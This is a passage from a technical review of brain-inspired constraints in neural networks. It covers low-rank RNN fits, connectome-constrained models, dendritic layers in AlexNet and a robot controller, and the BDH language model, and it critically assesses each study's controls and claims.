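Fitted models can have the wrong dynamics even when the original network is low-rank. Qian and colleagues also recorded a small share of the neurons in low-rank networks with chain-like wiring. The models fitted to these recordings had line attractors that the originals lacked, and in nonlinear networks some had false fixed points or repeating cycles. But when the original network had symmetric wiring and a real line attractor, the fits recovered it.

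Valente and colleagues had found that rank-one fits reproduced a network's activity well, and better than full-rank fits did, even with as little as 1 per cent of its neurons. This is compatible with Qian and colleagues' finding, because Valente and colleagues measured the match in activity, which was also excellent in the cases where Qian and colleagues found that the fitted networks had the wrong mechanism.

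Qian and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Shea, Duncker and others used light to disturb activity in the motor cortex of monkeys. Fitted networks with unconstrained weights did not readily predict the response, while low-rank networks captured how quickly the activity returned to its usual few dimensions. A low-rank network predicts a quick return almost automatically, because its recurrent wiring does not sustain activity in other directions. The experiment therefore supports one important consequence of low rank, but many different low-rank mechanisms would have predicted the same result.

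### Using learning as a test

Some differences in wiring may appear only when a network learns. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, study rank-one linear networks defined by one list of input weights, two of recurrent weights and one of output weights. Four numbers calculated from these lists determine what the network does. Another six have no effect on its output but influence how gradient descent changes the network.

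The simplest version has one unit and no recurrence. Its output is the input multiplied by an input weight m and an output weight z. The output equals the input both when m = z = 1 and when m = 0.5 and z = 2. But a small training step changes the product mz in proportion to m² + z², which is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. The second network therefore starts learning more than twice as fast.

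Ger and Barak built two larger networks with the same output, latent activity and response to input noise. When they trained both on a new task, only one reached a temporary plateau. They propose that experimenters could use learning in this way to probe circuits without stimulating them.

The equality applies to the latent variables. Each unit's own activity also depends on its weights, so an experimenter who recorded every unit might detect some of the hidden differences before any learning. A bigger obstacle to testing animals is that the predictions assume gradient descent. If an animal learns more slowly than expected, the cause could be its wiring, its learning rule or both.

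### Measured wiring as a constraint

Another response to the problem is to measure the wiring. A connectome is a map of the synapses between neurons, usually made from electron microscope images. It constrains a model much more tightly than Dale's law, because it specifies which neurons connect as well as which ones excite or inhibit.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways. The connectome did not include how strongly a synapse acts or how quickly a neuron responds, so they estimated those properties by training the network to detect motion in videos. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, even though they had not fitted it to any neural recordings.

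This is the most impressive prediction from a biological constraint in this area, but the fly's visual system is unusually well suited to such predictions. The same small circuit repeats across the eye, so a model can use the same unknown properties for all neurons of one type, and researchers already had a good idea of what the system computes. Few circuits in a mammal's cortex have either advantage.

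A network's wiring can leave its activity undetermined. For example, a tanh unit that excites itself with a known weight of 2 but has an unknown gain g follows dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(gx). With the same connectome, its activity always fades to zero if g = 0.4, but it is the one-bit memory again if g = 1.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of this uncertainty for networks with known wiring and unknown single-neuron properties. They found that many different dynamics are often compatible with one connectome, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which are correct. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026) draws the same conclusion from this work.

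The models of Qian and colleagues gave misleading results when fitted to recordings of a few neurons, but their wiring also had to be inferred. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections. If the connectome supplies them and each neuron has two unknown properties, only 2,000 numbers remain to be fitted. The model also includes the unrecorded neurons, so false feedback is not needed to replace their influence.

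Inputs from outside the mapped circuit can still cause errors. If an unseen input drives neurons A and B together, a fitted model may account for their correlation by making the connection from A to B too strong. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes stimulating A with light at random times to estimate its causal effect on B. The light is unrelated to the unseen input, so any consistent change in B that follows the light must come from A, and the estimate is accurate given enough data. The connectome shows which effects are plausible, so fewer experiments are needed.

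### Training networks that start from cortical data

Measurements from a brain can also guide a network trained to perform a task. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used data on the position, connections and activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex. They trained eleven kinds of RNN on three decision tasks, with 20 runs of each. They did not test whether the networks predicted activity in the mouse.

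Each of the three kinds of data had a separate role. Correlations between neurons' activity supplied the starting weights, the neurons' positions determined a penalty on long connections, and the wiring supplied a measure of how easily signals travel between two neurons. The two networks that combined starting weights based on activity correlations, real positions and a term for signal travel were among the best, with accuracies between 86 and 99 per cent. Several of the other networks stayed near chance on two of the tasks.

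Function-based starting weights helped most. Real positions gave a smaller but reliable gain over a regular grid, and the measure of signal travel had mixed effects. When Shakiba and colleagues allowed only positive recurrent weights, networks with function-based starting weights remained accurate, but every network with random starting weights fell to near-chance accuracy.

However, a permuted version of the function-based weights worked as well as the original, so it did not matter which neuron had which weights. Replacing the values at the existing connections with new ones drawn from the same distribution did reduce performance. Both results would make sense if the permutation only relabelled the neurons, because relabelling leaves the eigenvalues and singular values of the matrix unchanged, while the new values would have altered them.

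Li, Cornford and colleagues showed, by exchanging singular values, that such properties of the starting weights strongly affect training. The matching control here would be an artificial matrix with the same eigenvalues and singular values as the mouse matrix but no other connection to the brain. If it trained equally well, the benefit would come from a good starting point that engineers could create without cortical data.

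## Tests in larger vision, control and language models

Most networks in the earlier experiments have at most a few thousand units and learn from small datasets. A larger model may gain less from a biological constraint, because it has more data or already has a similar bias from another source. Several groups have put dendrites, separate excitation and inhibition, or low-rank wiring into more practical models for vision, robot control and language. Their comparisons often change several parts of the model at once, which makes the results harder to interpret than those from small networks.

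### Dendrites in place of AlexNet's dense layers

Safaai and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these tests on AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Its convolutional layers extract 9,216 features from each image. Two dense layers of 4,096 units each, with 54.5 million parameters in total, process these features, and a final layer scores the classes.

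The researchers replaced both layers with one population of 4,096 excitatory and 820 inhibitory dendritic neurons, each with a [2,2] tree. They left the pretrained convolutional layers unchanged and trained only the replacement and the final layer. The finished replacement has 1.38 million parameters, about one-fortieth as many as the layers it replaced.

The table compares it with other replacements that keep about the same number of parameters, and repeats the comparison at a budget of 0.23 million parameters. Scores are the percentage of test photographs classified correctly, averaged over five training runs. The last column shows how many parameters each design had to store during training at the larger budget.

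| Replacement | 1.38 million kept | 0.23 million kept | Stored in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunting trees, learned connections | 53.4 | 51.3 | 292 million |
| Additive trees, learned connections | 52.0 | 50.4 | 292 million |
| Sparse network, learned connections | 52.1 | 47.4 | 13.6 million |
| Sparse network, fixed connections | 52.1 | 45.8 | 1.4 million |
| Narrow dense network | 50.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 million |

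At the larger budget, the shunting trees beat the sparse network with learned connections by 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round they led by 2.3 points, but the conventional networks were overfitting. Adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, removed almost half of the lead.

Every replacement for AlexNet's dense layers scored below the untouched network. Retraining the original dense layers in the same way also lowered accuracy, to 52.6 per cent, so dendrites are not the only reason for the drop. Shunting trees reached 53.0 per cent in that experiment.

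Ordinary pruning worked about as well as dendrites. Safaai and colleagues kept the largest 1.29 million weights in AlexNet's dense layers, set the rest to zero and retrained the network, which then reached 53.3 per cent accuracy. When they instead replaced each dense layer with a product of two thin matrices, limiting the layers to ranks 57 and 63, accuracy dropped to about 49 per cent. At this budget, limiting rank was a much worse way to save parameters than removing individual connections, at least in feedforward layers. The pruned and low-rank layers both had the advantage of starting from AlexNet's trained weights, while the dendritic neurons started from random ones.

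### Why the candidate weights matter

During training, the shunting trees store more than five times as many parameters as the dense layers they replace. The excitatory neurons have 24,576 compartments in total, and each compartment stores a weight for each of the 9,216 features and 820 inhibitory neurons. It uses only the 40 strongest weights from the features and the 10 strongest from the inhibitory neurons, so about 99.5 per cent of its weights are unused at any step.

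This large bank of candidates makes training computationally demanding and the comparison unequal. The sparse network with learned connections had a bank only about a twentieth as large, so it had fewer chances to find useful connections.

Comparisons without the bank suggest that it contributes a lot. When Safaai and colleagues chose the shunting trees' connections at random and kept them fixed, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, from 53.0 to 51.3 per cent, which is more than the 1.3-point lead. In another experiment, neither the shunting trees nor the sparse network had spare candidates. The two were about equal after 50 passes through the training data, and the trees led by 0.7 points after 100. A sparse network with four times as many weights matched the trees.

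Additive trees had the same bank but did no better than the sparse networks at the larger budget, so the bank does not explain everything. When shunting and additive trees used the same procedure for setting the starting values, shunting beat addition by 0.9 points under one procedure and 1.9 under the other. The shunting rule therefore seems to give a small benefit of its own.

At the smaller budget, additive trees beat the sparse network with learned connections by 3.0 points and shunting trees beat it by 3.9, so most of the lead comes from something the two kinds of tree share. That could be the candidate bank or the width. The trees keep all 4,096 excitatory neurons at every budget, while the conventional networks use fewer parameters by becoming narrower. The dense network passes everything through only 16 hidden units, which probably explains its very low score. A sparse network with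 full width and an equally large bank would be a much better control.

### What did not carry over from small networks

On CIFAR-10, four-level shunting trees had been much more robust to noisy pixels than additive ones, but in AlexNet the two kinds of tree kept similar shares of their accuracy. Under moderate noise, both kept slightly more of their accuracy than the conventional replacements, and about as much as the unmodified AlexNet. When brightness varied widely from image to image, both kept slightly less than either the conventional replacements or the unmodified AlexNet.

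One reason for the change may be that the trees in AlexNet have two levels instead of four. Another may be that the noise passes through the convolutional layers before it reaches the trees. These layers combine neighbouring pixels, so the dendrites no longer receive independent noise on each input.

Local sampling also brought no benefit in AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, in a network with no good bias for images, branches worked better when each drew its pixels from a small window. In AlexNet, shunting trees with fixed connections scored 51.3 per cent when branches sampled all the features, about the same with nested local windows, and 50.4 per cent with randomly placed windows. AlexNet's convolutional layers already exploit the way neighbouring pixels are related, so building the same assumption into the dendrites brought no further gain.

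### Changing the convolution itself

Some researchers have instead modified the convolutional layers. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dendritic Convolution for Noise Image Recognition*, add products of neighbouring inputs to the usual weighted sum, as a model of how signals interact on a dendrite. For a patch of inputs x_i with weights w_i, their filter computes

y = Σ_i w_i (x_i + α x_i S) + b,

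where S is the sum of all the inputs in the patch and α is a constant. The factor 1 + αS is the same for every input, so the formula simplifies to

y = (1 + αS) Σ_i w_i x_i + b.

The filter computes an ordinary weighted sum, then scales it according to the patch's total input. With α = 0.1 and S = 4, the sum grows by 40 per cent.

Xue and colleagues argue that the products weaken isolated noisy pixels, because these have little in common with their neighbours. The formula does not support this, since a noisy pixel gets the same factor as every other pixel in its patch. If α is positive, the filter also amplifies strong inputs, whereas shunting inhibition compresses them. The filter may still help for some other reason. However, it is a weak test of dendritic structure because its formula contains no separate branches.

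The researchers replaced ordinary convolution with their own version in three image classifiers and three object detectors. They kept the rest of the architecture and the training settings the same, so the baseline was well matched. On CIFAR-10 test images with six kinds of noise, the modified classifiers did better than the originals in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Xue and colleagues' headline figures are relative improvements, which look larger than the absolute gains. For the classifier EfficientNet-B0, they report an improvement of 11.2 per cent. Averaging the scores in their table gives a rise from 23.8 to 26.7 per cent accuracy, on a task where guessing gives 10 per cent. Their text puts the average rise at 4.05 points, which does not match the table. One detector's 33 per cent improvement under gamma noise is a rise from 0.071 to 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1.

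The published tables cover only noisy images. Without scores on clean images, readers cannot tell whether the new filter protects against noise or makes these networks more accurate in general. The experiments also do not compare the filter with other ways of rescaling activity, such as squeeze-and-excitation, an established method that adjusts the strength of each channel in a convolutional network.

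Park, Zhang and Choe (2025), in *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*, test excitation and inhibition instead. They add two sets of connections within a convolutional layer, with a penalty that pushes the average weight of one set above zero and the average weight of the other below zero. This is much looser than Dale's law because individual weights can have the wrong sign, and because the same units feed both sets, so one unit can excite some targets and inhibit others.

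Park and colleagues used the same network without the penalty as their baseline. On CIFAR-10, the best of four versions of the penalty raised accuracy from 50.8 to 53.5 per cent, while the worst lowered it slightly. The baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over five runs, compared with 1.1 for the best penalty, so the gain may come mainly from avoiding a few bad runs. They also tried several strengths for each penalty, which gave the constrained networks more chances of a good result.

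These convolutional networks are tiny, with four channels per layer, and process greyscale images. In a companion experiment with slightly larger networks, Park and colleagues fed a layer's activity back through the same connections five times. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 50 to 58.6 per cent without adding parameters or separating excitation and inhibition. Recurrence looks more useful here than that separation, though it also gives the network more steps of computation.

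### Dendrites in a robot controller

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DS-VLA*, build the part that produces the movements from three layers of 1,536 spiking units, each with two dendritic branches. The branches receive different inputs and forget at different rates. A gate on each unit limits how much new input they accept:

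d_new = βd_old + (1 − β)(1 − g)I.

Here d is the branch's stored state, β sets how slowly it fades, I is the new input and g, between 0 and 1, is the strength of inhibition. Suppose the stored state is 1, β is 0.9 and a disturbance produces an input of 5. With the gate fully open (g = 0), the state jumps to 1.4. With g = 0.8, it stays at 1.0. The gate can therefore protect the stored state from a sudden disturbance if it learns to detect one.

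The researchers tested the model on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects. In the disturbed runs, they added noise to the robot's movements for ten steps and reversed its gripper command. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Normal runs | Disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| DS-VLA | 91.6 | 87.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 39.5 |
| FAST | 95.2 | 23.9 |
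| π0 | 94.2 | 28.6 |
| GR00T | 86.5 | 30.8 |

DS-VLA far outperformed the other models under disturbance. The gap was even larger on the longest tasks, where DS-VLA completed 77.8 per cent and no other model completed more than 1.2 per cent. Longer and stronger disturbances reduced DS-VLA's overall success to 71.7 and then 46.0 per cent.

However, the baselines are four different robot controllers, so the comparison does not show that dendrites cause the difference. DS-VLA also has a recurrent network that takes the robot's last 16 states as input. In addition, DS-VLA predicts each sequence of movements twice, using the first prediction to update its estimate of the robot's state. Either feature could help it recover from a bad movement. The models may also differ in how many planned movements they carry out before observing the scene again. A matched control would replace DS-VLA's dendritic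 layers with ordinary ones of the same size and keep everything else the same.

The only ablation removes the gate but keeps the branches. Success fell by 18.0 points in normal runs and 20.9 in disturbed ones, to about 74 and 66 per cent. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of inhibition. The gate clearly improves the model's performance, but it explains little of the model's resistance to disturbance. Without the gate, disturbance lowered success by about 7 points, compared with about 4 for the full model and more than 55 for each of the other controllers. Most of the robustness must come from the branches, the spiking units or some other part of the design, and the ablation cannot show which.

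Removing the gates also halves the number of weights that the dendritic layers use, because a unit's two branches divide its inputs between them, while its gate has a weight for every input. Some of the 18-point loss in normal runs could come from that reduction.

### A language model with low-rank wiring and sparse activity

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) combines several brain-inspired features in BDH, a language model architecture from the company Pathway. BDH has many more units than a conventional language model of the same size, and low-rank wiring makes this practical. A version with 25 million parameters has 32,768 units. A full matrix of connections among them would have over a billion entries, but BDH uses three matrices of 32,768 by 256, which together contain about 25 million. The units' combined activity shrinks to 256 numbers before it passes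 back to them.

That rank is low for so many units, but still far too high for the kind of two-dimensional plot of the dynamics that makes a rank-two RNN easy to analyse.

The model stores its memory of the text in temporary connection strengths. When activity in one unit precedes activity in another, the connection between them strengthens by the product of the two activities, so activities of 0.5 and 0.4 add 0.2. The version that runs on ordinary hardware stores a compressed form of these connections. Activity is never negative, and in a typical training run about 5 per cent of the units end up active at once.

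Kosowski and colleagues trained BDH and transformers similar to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the same data at equal parameter counts, from 10 million to 1 billion. They report that the two performed similarly on language and translation. In the translation experiment, the BDH version that matched the transformer at every size had gates that the basic design lacks.

BDH uses the same three matrices in every layer, so it uses each weight several times per token. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer and uses each weight once per token. BDH may therefore need more computation to match the performance of a transformer with the same number of parameters.

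The researchers also report that BDH generally learns more from each token of training data, as a model with a good inductive bias should. But BDH differs from the transformer in its attention mechanism, shared layers, width and non-negative activity as well as its rank, and any of these could be responsible. A billion parameters is also small for a current language model, so it is unclear whether the advantage would survive in a much larger model trained on far more data.

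BDH provides no test of Dale's law, although Kosowski and colleagues describe its units as forming an excitatory and an inhibitory circuit. They obtain the two circuits by writing the trained connections as one non-negative matrix minus another, which is possible for any matrix. For example,

[[0.4, −0.3], [−0.2, 0.5]] = [[0.4, 0], [0, 0.5]] − [[0, 0.3], [0.2, 0]].

The first unit here excites itself and inhibits the second, so the matrix breaks Dale's law, but it still splits easily into two circuits. Additional inhibitory units could carry the negative part, as in a DANN. However, the split only describes the trained network and does not affect which solution training finds. BDH also matches this brain-like circuit exactly only when a normalisation step is left out, and the researchers say models generally do not train without any normalisation.

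The interpretability claims are more relevant to the borrowed features. Kosowski and colleagues report that particular connections strengthen whenever the text mentions a particular concept, even in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. They also found strongly modular wiring. If the link between connections and concepts is reliable, an analyst could read part of the model's working memory directly, which is difficult in a transformer.

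Researchers would still have to alter these connections to find out whether the model relies on them. It is also unclear which feature makes the connections readable. Sparse activity is a plausible candidate, and the weight-sparse transformers described earlier became easier to read without any biological constraint. Training versions of BDH that differ only in rank, or only in whether activity can be negative, would show whether either constraint affects readability.
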